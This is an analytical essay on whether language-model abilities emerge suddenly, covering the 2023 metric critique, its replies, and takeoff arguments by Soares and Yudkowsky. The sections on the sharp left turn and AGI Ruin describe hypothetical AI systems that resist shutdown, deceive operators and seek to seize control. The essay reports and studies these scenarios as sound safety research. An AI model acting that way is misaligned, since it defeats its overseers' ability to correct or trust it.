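The word "emergence" made it easy to move from one of these conclusions to another. A 2024 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum traced how researchers had used the word. The philosopher G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875 for systems that nobody can explain from their parts alone, such as a flock of birds. In that sense, language models of every size show emergence.

The critic dated the newer sense to a September 2021 paper on safety problems in machine learning by Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and two colleagues. They wrote that machine-learning systems often gain capabilities spontaneously, and argued that this unpredictability called for more safety research. They cited the GPT-3 paper and a paper on computer vision as evidence. According to the critic, neither paper described its results that way, and the letters "emerge" do not appear in the GPT-3 paper. Hendrycks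 and his colleagues had drawn the conclusion themselves, from results that fitted it. That doesn't make it wrong, but the citations don't show that anyone else had reached it.

The critic also found that some definitions were circular. Some authors define a large language model as one that has emergent abilities, and define emergent abilities as those that large models have and small ones lack. Under those definitions, large language models have emergent abilities whatever the experiments show. Meanwhile, the idea had reached policymakers, including members of the United States House science committee, who mentioned emergence in a December 2023 letter to the government's standards institute.

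The critic would have preferred another word but accepted that sharp transitions are real, and that developers are more likely to see one when they increase a model's inputs by a larger amount in one step. The critic also acknowledged that the models' abilities had surprised people, but blamed the companies, which could have documented these abilities before release.

The ambiguity matters most for deception. Someone may call deception emergent because no developer set out to train it, and a listener who has read Wei and colleagues may take this to mean that it will appear suddenly. Steinhardt's incentive argument supports only the claim that deception can arise without a developer setting out to train it.

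### The sharp left turn

In June 2022, Soares, who led MIRI at the time, published a scenario in *A central AI alignment problem* that became one of the standard statements of the discontinuity view. In the scenario, some team eventually has an AI that works well far outside the situations it trained on. It masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. Soares called this change the "sharp left turn". He considered it dangerous because the AI's abilities carry over to the new situations but its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, does not.

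His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and this gave them hunger and sexual desire. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they kept acting on those desires rather than adopting reproduction as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

Soares then imagines a laboratory that trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds. The AI pursues goals that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI starts to resist being switched off and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

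Soares explains the mismatch by comparing general competence to a well that systems slide into. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately because those lessons share a logical structure, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and money. Training of almost any kind therefore pushes a system towards general competence. But a competent system can pursue almost any goal, and no similarly strong force pulls it towards the one its developers wanted. In a follow-up post, Soares argued that current research proposals neglected this problem.

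The scenario depends on the turn being sharp. Soares considered the obvious objection, essentially Christiano's, that a larger organisation should already have a slightly worse AI that stops any single system from taking control of the future. He replied that evolution is the one real example of intelligence developing, and that it produced a sharp turn. With their machines, humans fly far faster and higher than other animals and carry far more weight.

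He knew the usual objections: natural selection was not optimising very intelligently, humans may not be so far above the evolutionary trend, and the decisive step may have been the invention of culture, which an AI growing up inside human culture could not repeat. He chose not to argue further, so the post's case for a sharp turn relies on a single example. A commenter asked whether raising a child should also count as an example.

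Soares doesn't cite scaling curves, and his argument doesn't depend on an AI that rewrites itself. He notes that self-improvement is one way an AI could take the "sharp left turn", but that humans outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds. He also said in advance that language models getting better at answering moral questions would not reassure him, though a technical understanding of intelligence might.

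Other alignment researchers later broke the sharp left turn scenario into separate claims and listed an abrupt transition as optional. They suggested that such a transition could happen if an AI had many skills that all depended on one it lacked, such as knowing that it is an AI in training and how its deployment works. Once it gained the missing skill, it could use all the others at once. They compared this to a prompt with a few examples, which can bring out an ability that a model already has. This proposed mechanism is the closest link between the sharp left turn and the research on emergent abilities, but nobody had observed it producing general intelligence.

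Later critics also disagreed about the analogy to evolution. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejected it outright. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, revised it and found grounds for both reassurance and concern. He also set out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He traced part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes the AI will have, and ended up mostly pessimistic.

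### Yudkowsky's grounds

Yudkowsky held the discontinuity view well before anyone had a scaling curve for GPT-3. In 2018, he answered new arguments for gradual takeoff with the example of human evolution, as *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* records.

His other two arguments also come from outside the emergence research. The first is about self-improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his earlier argument about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so there is no reason to expect it to take the usual year and a half to develop the next generation of hardware. The second is that the first transformative AI will come from a new idea rather than from adding parameters to GPT-3, just as the Wright brothers built the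 first plane that could fly rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that had failed. If that is right, scaling curves for GPT-3 and its relatives are little help in predicting the jump, because they show what happens when the design stays the same.

The same essay contains a version of the argument that fits the curves better. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to conquest of the world. Developers might likewise scale up their models a hundredfold several times with modest results, then do so once more with overwhelming results.

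Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the danger, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first appeared in June 2022, the same month as Wei and colleagues' survey. Its passages on sudden change cite no research on emergent abilities, but they mention AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. The main argument is that an AI's incentives change as it becomes more capable. Developers can safely correct an AI only while its mistakes are survivable, and whatever it learns then must still hold when its mistakes could kill everyone. Some problems will not appear during the safe period, because a weak system has no use for deceiving its programmers and no reason to try to replace them when it could not succeed.

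*AGI Ruin* roughly estimates that, if deception is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of very intelligent systems will appear only after deception does. Researchers could try to produce these problems early and study them, but they would have to foresee which ones were coming.

Under this argument, dangerous behaviour may appear without warning even if every underlying ability improves smoothly. An AI's planning skill could rise by the same small amount each month, and its behaviour would still change abruptly when deception became its best option. Scaling curves for arithmetic or translation neither support nor weaken the argument.

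### The argument in premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares set out an argument from emergent abilities to a sudden takeoff. Written out in full, it needs four premises.

1. As developers scale up language models, some abilities appear sharply, at a scale that nobody knew beforehand.
2. Further scaling will bring more abilities of this kind.
3. General intelligence is one such ability, or a group of abilities that arrive together. **The 2022 data do not supply this premise.**
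4. Developers increase scale in steps large enough to pass over the weaker versions.

Therefore, general intelligence may arrive in a large jump over what came before.

The 2022 papers give direct though imperfect evidence that some abilities appear sharply, and it is reasonable to expect more such abilities. The claim that developers scale up in large steps also has some support, since GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. One participant in the 2021 thread observed that every S-shaped curve has a gradual stretch if someone looks closely enough, but a developer who takes steps that large can land halfway up the curve without seeing the gradual stretch.

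The abilities that Wei and colleagues reported emerged at widely different scales. If general intelligence consists of many abilities that each emerge at a different scale, it could grow gradually even though every one of them jumps. The closest thing to evidence that abilities emerge together is the group of exam subjects that emerged with the largest Chinchilla model, but the next largest model tested was enough smaller that the subjects could have improved one after another between the two sizes.

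Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap with an argument from evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for tasks like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other people, but the same brain can also build nuclear plants, which suggests that very different skills share a common core. O'Gara had already rejected this idea, arguing that intelligence is not a single thing. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that general intelligence arrives as a unit can't assign more than a one in ten chance to a sudden takeoff by this route, however many abrupt curves researchers find.

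## What did the 2023 metric critique show?

The metric critique is Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's April 2023 argument that a family of language models can improve steadily at a task while its scores seem to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly blamed the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. They also said that researchers had given small models too few questions to detect a low but real success rate, and had tested too few large models to see how performance rose with size.

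Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress on written answers. The critique expressed this idea as a formula and tested predictions from it. It also extended the explanation to multiple-choice tests, which Wei's group had cited as evidence that scoring couldn't explain everything.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The derivation starts with a scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

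loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

Schaeffer and colleagues chose this form for illustration, and any smooth fall would do. Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability that the model gives to the correct token is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

As N grows, the loss shrinks towards zero and p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

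accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is about L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The two measures compare as follows for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

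Between 80 and 95 per cent per token, the model goes from failing about nine times in ten to succeeding more often than not.

How abrupt the improvement looks also depends on which model sizes are available. In March 2023, OpenAI offered outside researchers four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Suppose that loss on a ten-token task halves each time the parameter count quadruples, and that the 6.7-billion model gets 70 per cent of tokens right. From smallest to largest, the models would then get about 21, 45, 70 and 93 per cent of tokens right, and the whole answer right about 0, 0.03, 3 and 50 per cent of the time. Much of the jump from 3 to 50 per cent comes from the 26-fold difference in size between the two largest models.

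Graphs of this kind usually show model size on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Under the formula, a longer answer moves the whole curve on such a graph to the right without making it steeper, so more of the available models land on the flat part at the bottom.

The assumption that errors are independent is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues admit the problem in a footnote, but they kept the assumption because the results resembled the published curves. If errors always occurred together, a model that got 80 per cent of tokens right would also get 80 per cent of whole answers right, rather than the 11 per cent predicted under independence, and exact scoring would create no extra sharpness.

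The derivation also assumes that loss on the task itself falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a huge body of text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that this differs from the loss on a particular answer. The formula therefore proves that smooth improvement can look sharp, but only experiments can establish whether a given ability did improve smoothly.

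### Four metrics

The experiments compare two all-or-nothing metrics with two that register partial progress.

| Metric | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | 1 if the output is identical to the correct answer, otherwise 0 | Higher |
| Multiple choice grade | 1 if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, otherwise 0 | Higher |
| Token edit distance | The number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer | Lower |
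| Brier score | The squared gap between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), added up over the options | Lower |

If the correct sum is 7265 and each digit is one token, a model that writes 7264 scores 0 on exact match and has an edit distance of 1. An output of 1111 also scores 0, but its edit distance is 4.

Suppose a model's probability for the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 10 to 45 per cent. Its multiple choice grade stays at 0, while its Brier score improves from 1.62 to 0.605. A further rise to 55 per cent increases the grade to 1, but the Brier score improves only to 0.405.

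### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models on arithmetic, one of the best-known examples of emergence. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact scoring, accuracy on answers with four or five digits showed the familiar pattern, staying flat and then rising steeply as model size increased. Token edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly with model size.

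The formula also predicts how accuracy changes with answer length. The researchers compared targets of one to five digits and found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with length, as p^L implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is the paper's strongest result because it confirms a specific numerical pattern as well as the general claim that one curve looks smoother than another. It also suggests that the formula's false assumption of independence causes little error on these two tasks.

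The researchers then generated more test questions. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, but on 10,000 questions it would get about ten right. On the larger tests, all four models scored above chance, so the smaller ones did have some ability to do the sums. The researchers plotted these accuracies on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent takes up as much height as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent. The improvement looks smooth on that scale, but the same scores plotted on an ordinary scale would still be flat and then steep.

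Rescoring did not change the models' outputs. The sharp rise under exact match still correctly describes how often the models got the whole sum right, and someone adding up invoices needs the whole sum to be right. But the experiment removes a reason to think that something inside the models changed suddenly, or that the small models were making no progress.

The evidence for smoothness has the same weakness as the evidence for jumps. Results from four models can't show what happens between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters under any metric. Schaeffer and colleagues also already had the largest model's outputs when they drew the smooth curve. They did not use a curve fitted to smaller models to predict a larger model's performance, which other researchers tried later.

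"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" advised forecasters to consider continuous or linear metrics, which it called "probably better" for the purpose. Even then, converting forecast per-token accuracy into the share of fully correct answers magnifies any error. If a developer expects 90 per cent accuracy per token and the model reaches 95, the developer will have forecast that about 35 per cent of ten-token answers would be correct, when the true figure is about 60.

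### Which metrics produced the jumps

PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private, so the researchers could not rescore their outputs and used the published results from BIG-bench instead. They reasoned that jumps caused by scoring should cluster under certain metrics, while a real change in the models should appear under every reasonable metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" calculated the BIG-bench emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's contributors preferred, at most five showed possible emergence. In the tasks that Wei had labelled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under just four metrics, and more than 92 per cent of those abilities appeared under multiple choice grade or exact string match.

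These figures don't settle whether the metrics cause the jumps. If most tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. Several of the 39 metrics, such as a gender stereotype score, measure social bias and probably suit only a handful of tasks. Comparing metrics on the same task gives better evidence. BIG-bench often applies several metrics to one task, and the jumps were missing under the others.

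Wei and colleagues had rescored three written tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained, which seemed to count against the critique. In the paper's appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these two metrics can themselves change abruptly. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference answer and takes the geometric mean of the four results. If any result is zero, the whole score is zero, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, both metrics fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 per cent. This weakens Wei's check considerably, though Wei's group had also used BLEURT, a metric for similarity of meaning that Schaeffer and colleagues did not analyse in the appendix.

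Schaeffer and colleagues also worried that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some curves might look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their figures multiply to 88,000. Either number is large enough to make the worry reasonable, but they did not estimate how many of the reported jumps occurred by chance.

### Multiple-choice tests

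The formula p^L explains little about multiple-choice questions, where the model makes a single choice and no errors compound. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the jumps in scores on these questions to discontinuous grading, since the grade switches from 0 to 1 as soon as the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other.

A discontinuous metric can explain a sudden jump in the score on one question. A benchmark score averages over many questions, and if different questions switch from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average climbs gradually. The average jumps only if many questions switch over the same narrow range of sizes, and the discontinuity alone doesn't explain why they would.

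The direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. On some tasks, LaMDA seemed to gain an ability suddenly when scored with multiple choice grade. These jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored the same tasks with the Brier score.

Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, objected that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task. On a test with four options per question, each equally likely to be correct, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is twice as good, since lower scores are better. Neither model knows anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge.

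Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest model beat this kind of blind guess on the four LaMDA tasks in the critique. If so, the smaller models improved smoothly because they became less confident in their wrong answers, which fits Wei's group's finding that larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The calculation is tentative because Du and colleagues had to infer that the published scores had been divided by the number of options.

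The researchers also trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, and C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2. Once the researchers allowed for guessing, the same threshold appeared whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score, so a continuous metric did not remove the turning point. Beyond the threshold, performance climbed gradually. This is good evidence that some abilities have a definite starting point, but not that models master them suddenly.

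The three researchers who wrote the original critique later helped to show why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed five model families through each step of the scoring. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40 per cent answers correctly if it gives the three wrong options 20 per cent each, but fails if it puts the other 60 per cent on a single wrong option. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

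On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the correlation between training compute and the probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Measuring that probability relative to the other listed options lowered the share to about 40 per cent. Switching to the Brier score, the continuous metric that the 2023 critique recommended for these tests, did not restore the lost correlation, and switching to accuracy weakened it further. The metric can therefore make a score hard to predict, as the critique argued, but using the Brier score instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem.

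The critique explains jumps in arithmetic much better than jumps in multiple-choice tests. This is a serious gap, because Schaeffer and colleagues reported in their April 2023 preprint that emergent abilities appeared most often under the Multiple Choice Grade metric.

### Jumps made to order

In a third set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create apparent emergence. They chose computer vision because they knew of no reports of abrupt gains there.

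For its experiments on image models, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. As the networks grew, the average error in the reconstructed images fell smoothly. The paper then defined a metric that counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff. For some cutoffs, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply, much like a published curve for a BIG-bench task on the periodic table.

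Two further experiments used all-or-nothing scoring. In the first, transformers, the type of network used in language models, classified handwritten characters with accuracy that rose steadily with size. When the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a short sequence right, accuracy seemed to jump instead. They saw the same effect in an older type of network that reads handwritten digits, especially when they tested only a few sizes.

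These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce an apparent jump, even in networks that nobody thought had emergent abilities. This doesn't establish that a metric produced any particular jump in a language model, since a false jump in one family of models doesn't rule out a real one in another.

### The limits that the paper sets

Schaeffer and colleagues made a weaker claim in the published paper than in the preprint. In the April preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version for the NeurIPS conference in December, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. But the published abstract is less careful and presents the choice of metric as the explanation for emergent abilities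 in general.

The final version lists the lack of access to private models such as PaLM as a limitation. This affects many of the reported cases, because most of the BIG-bench abilities on Wei's list first emerged with PaLM. It also affects Word in Context, a task PaLM succeeded on after GPT-3 had failed. The researchers could use their survey to identify the metrics behind those PaLM results, but they could not rescore the answers.

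Schaeffer and colleagues also changed how they treated rival explanations between the preprint and the published version. One group had proposed that scaling laws contain breaks, points at which performance starts to follow a different power law, so that some abrupt gains are real. In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues set their metric critique against this idea, but in the published version they accepted that both could be true of different abilities. Another group had suggested that text contains many separate skills and that larger networks learn more of them, so a task that requires several skills would become possible only once a network had them all. Schaeffer and colleagues called this idea very interesting and thought it deserved more study.

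Later surveys leave the question open. Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. In some experiments, for example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce results that fall into two separate groups. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

In the paper's last limitation, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and that they knew of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds. If people find a model useful only once it is almost always right, its usefulness could rise sharply while its error rate per token falls smoothly.

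## How was the critique used to argue for gradual progress, and what was the reply?

The metric critique concerned how people score language models, but some readers drew conclusions from it about the safety of future AI. In May 2023 the forecaster Matthew Barnett called the critique some evidence against the idea that AI will suddenly begin to understand things. In the same month HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that nobody needs to worry about stumbling on general AI by accident. In September 2024 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng concluded that if AI ever learns to deceive people, they will have "plenty of time" to stop it.

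Ng's conclusion is the strongest, and it needs four premises.

1. As developers scale up a model, the skill behind each ability improves smoothly.
2. Because the improvement is smooth, developers can predict the scale at which an ability will become dangerous.
3. Developers will notice the danger approaching, because they will run the right tests and the tests will give accurate results.
4. Developers or governments will act before the ability does serious harm.

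The critique supports only the first premise, and only for some tasks. The researchers did not forecast any new model's performance or study how companies and governments respond to warnings.

The best-known defenders of the continuity view don't seem to have relied on the critique. Christiano made his economic argument years before the critique appeared, and there is no prominent example of him, Davidson or the computer scientist Yann LeCun, another sceptic of sudden takeoff, citing it as evidence.

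### Would understanding suddenly click into place?

Barnett posted the abstract of the preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues on the forum LessWrong on 2 May 2023, four days after it appeared, and gave two reasons he thought it was important. First, he argued that if abilities are predictable, people can forecast dangerous ones, which strengthens the case for building many benchmarks that track how abilities improve with scale. Second, he called the paper some evidence against the idea that "understanding is discontinuous", meaning that important abilities will suddenly click together at some level. He considered this idea one of the main intuitions behind "foom", slang for an extremely fast takeoff.

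One commenter liked the paper but thought it was only very weak evidence against understanding suddenly clicking into place, which seems right. If understanding did click into place at some scale, performance on many different tasks would probably turn upwards at about that scale, even under metrics that give partial credit. GPT-3's arithmetic showed no such turn, but the researchers had only four models, and arithmetic is a small part of understanding. Du and colleagues later found that performance on two broad exams began to improve at the same loss threshold. That is slightly closer to a click, but the improvement from there was gradual.

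Another commenter doubted that smooth curves were useful at all. Repeating Gwern's 2021 complaint about forecasts based on loss, they wrote that they didn't know at what perplexity a model could reorganise a large program without help, develop a new pathogen or improve its own training. Barnett answered that someone could build a benchmark that measures hacking well, and that performance on it should then scale predictably under the right metric. The commenter replied that scores on past benchmarks of this kind had either not improved smoothly or had stopped tracking performance on the real task at an unexpected time.

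Barnett asked for examples. The commenter cited from memory the ratings of Go programs, the scale at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to work, language models' arithmetic, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which seemed to have had almost no precursor. They had no charts to hand and admitted that the question needed more work. Barnett thought the main problem was that few people had tried to build good benchmarks, even for mathematics. The exchange therefore left the second premise unsettled.

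### A known threshold and an unknown one

In the thread, Barnett compared two imaginary forecasts about hacking. In the first, language models suddenly become competent hackers at 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, while in the second this happens just as suddenly but at a level nobody can predict. Both forecasts are worrying, but Barnett said the second would worry him far more.

The ability arrives equally sharply in both cases, but people could prepare for it differently. Under the first forecast, a developer could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP without special precautions against hacking, and software companies could plan to fix their worst security flaws before anyone reached 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 30,000 times the amount used to train GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³). Under the second, any training run larger than the last might produce a model that can hack, so developers would have to take precautions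 every time or accept the risk.

The contrast shows why unpredictability matters more than sharpness for safety. A useful forecast also has to account for better training methods, which have often given smaller models abilities that once required larger ones. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP would fall to about 10²⁷ in a little over three years. A developer who relied on the original figure would then not expect the ability in a model trained with a tenth of that compute.

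Barnett hoped for the first kind of forecast because a change of metric can straighten a steep curve. Suppose an answer has ten digits and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points to a model's chance of getting each digit right. If errors are independent, three successive models with chances of 50, 60 and 70 per cent per digit get the whole answer right about 0.1, 0.6 and 2.8 per cent of the time. A forecaster can take the tenth root of each score to recover the per-digit chances, then extend the straight line to 80 and 90 per cent. Raising those two figures to the tenth power gives forecasts of about 11 and 35 per cent for the next two models' whole-answer scores.

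A commenter pointed out that anyone can straighten a rising curve after seeing it, which doesn't show that they could have predicted it. The method works for the ten-digit answer because the forecaster knows the number of digits and knows that errors are independent. For hacking, nobody knows how many separate things a model has to get right, or whether failures on them tend to occur together, so a forecaster would have to guess which transformation to use.

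### Were the smooth metrics chosen in hindsight?

Gwern developed this objection further, saying that emergence had interested him because it appeared under natural metrics such as accuracy, which people had chosen before they knew how scores would change with scale. Nobody had designed the BIG-bench tasks to show jumps, and accuracy often corresponds to what people want from a model. Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen measures such as token edit distance after the jumps were known, and used different measures for different tasks. Gwern thought it was wrong to advertise this as a way of predicting emergence.

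Barnett replied that edit distance and the Brier score were not much less natural than accuracy, since someone who had never heard of emergence might easily want to give partial credit for a nearly correct answer. He thought teachers often mark answers right or wrong because finer marking takes effort and they can't see the probabilities in a student's head. He accepted that multiple choice grade was a fairly natural metric but thought exact string match was less so, and he therefore found jumps on that metric unsurprising and not very interesting.

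He is right that nobody invented these metrics to explain emergence away. A meteorologist proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. But Gwern's complaint was mainly about selection. With dozens of established metrics available, a researcher who already knows the results can probably find one that makes a given curve look smooth, and choosing an established metric after the fact doesn't make the result a forecast.

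Barnett also predicted that if researchers kept using edit distance and the Brier score, progress on most benchmarks would continue without jumps. He argued that this result would at least partly refute the charge of fitting curves after the fact. The test is fair because it fixes the metrics in advance, but it checks only whether future curves are smooth. A smooth curve can still bend, so Barnett could be right while a forecaster who extended the curve was badly wrong about the next model. About two and a half years later, a commenter in the thread asked what the metrics had successfully predicted in the meantime.

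### Would people see general AI coming?

Stanford HAI had earlier published Wei and Bommasani's article on emergent abilities. On 8 May 2023 it published *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a news article about the critique by Stanford researchers. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* began with the fear that a larger model might be unpredictable and even malevolent. It quoted an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments and warned of unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. The article suggested that people could perhaps set this particular concern aside.

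HAI's article ended by telling readers not to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence. Schaeffer was a little more careful, saying that general AI might have huge consequences but that if it emerged, "we should be able to see it coming". HAI's heading for this passage made the stronger claim that general AI "will be foreseeable".

Stanford HAI's article also makes mistakes about the debate and the paper. It says people sometimes call emergent properties "sharp left turns" because of the shape of the graphs. But Soares uses the phrase for a scenario in which alignment fails. He based that scenario on human evolution rather than benchmark scores, so a new metric for arithmetic can't refute it.

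The article also reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence, while the conference paper reports possible emergence on at most five of 39. HAI wrote the article two weeks before Schaeffer and colleagues revised their preprint on 22 May, so an earlier count may explain the difference. The article makes a more serious mistake in claiming that the 25 metrics revealed continuous, linear growth in ability. The paper's emergence score is also low when results go up and down without improving, so a low score is not evidence of steady growth.

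HAI's claims are as confident as those in the April preprint, which the researchers later softened. But even the April version wouldn't justify HAI's conclusion, because abilities could improve smoothly without anyone knowing which measurement to watch or what value would mean that general AI was close.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, uses an analogy to explain how the critique could be right that skill improves smoothly even when scores jump abruptly. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, December 2023), he describes an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps increases continuously with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply.

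Suppose the athlete's best jumps rise from 70 to 80 to 90 centimetres over three months. A coach can predict success in the fourth month, because the coach can measure each jump and knows the height of the hurdle. People have no agreed way to measure current AI models on a single scale of general ability, or to say how much ability general AI would require.

### Abilities that are all or nothing

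Barak didn't think all emergent abilities were a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can send it off course. If a task has 50 steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 61 per cent. The critique uses the same formula, but here the all-or-nothing result matters because half of a proof is of little use.

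Someone could still predict the jump by measuring each step separately. Barak objected that people often don't know how to break a hard task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. A developer might therefore know exactly what loss a model would reach, but not which tasks it could do beyond those a model with a tenth of the compute could do.

Work by Barak and five colleagues on parity learning illustrates the difficulty. In this puzzle, a network has to work out whether a hidden selection of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Both the error rate and the loss fell abruptly during training. Progress was more gradual in the network's internal weights on the digits that mattered, but someone looking for it there would have had to know which digits those were. Progress can therefore be gradual and still give no warning to people who don't already understand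 the solution. The experiment followed one network through training rather than a series of larger networks, so it doesn't show how often this happens as models grow.

Wei had made a similar case earlier in 2023 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that an all-or-nothing metric is often the right one. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and the amount of credit would be arbitrary.

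Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let people predict the score they cared about. A measure used this way is called a surrogate metric. For example, a developer might record the loss and exact-match accuracy of several small models, forecast the loss of a large one, and convert that forecast into accuracy. Wei said he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked, and his group's own loss curves from 2022 had not made such predictions possible.

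Wei also gave examples that a change of metric doesn't easily explain. On a BIG-bench task that asks models to write words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink. Loss already gives credit for partial improvement, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause. In other cases, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Under the critique's formula, accuracy on whole answers can't fall while accuracy per token is rising, so something other than exact scoring must account for the dip. These examples limit the first premise as well as the second, though Wei did not say how common they were.

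Wei accepted that the improvement might look continuous if someone trained models at enough intermediate sizes, but pointed out that companies don't do this. Even if they did, he argued, researchers couldn't use the flat part of the curve to predict where the rise would begin. He said researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but couldn't predict other behaviour even from models with half its compute.

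A commenter in Barnett's thread who linked to Wei's reply proposed that an ability's emergence is a mirage if and only if people can predict the ability by extending the curve of a smooth surrogate. By this standard, the critique had not shown in 2023 that the emergence of any dangerous ability was a mirage, because nobody had identified a surrogate for such an ability and tested it on a model still in training.

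The critique can still be useful for safety. Another commenter took it as a reason to look for continuous measures, use larger sets of test questions and test more large models. They gave the example of an AI that designs pathogens, which might be harmless when it can do 90 per cent of the work and catastrophic when it can do all of it. A measure of partial progress would be hard to design, but they thought it would be worse to assume that nobody could ever predict such an ability. This is a better use of the paper than HAI's, because it treats predictability as something researchers still have to achieve.

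### Would there be plenty of time?

In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, Ng (2024) expected that people would see AI getting better at deception before it could fool them. He compared AI to his children. During a game of hide-and-seek, his five-year-old daughter hid in a closet and told her three-year-old brother to say that she was in the bathroom. Ng heard her whispering the plan, and the boy overacted badly. Ng thought his children might learn to fool him one day, but he would see them improving.

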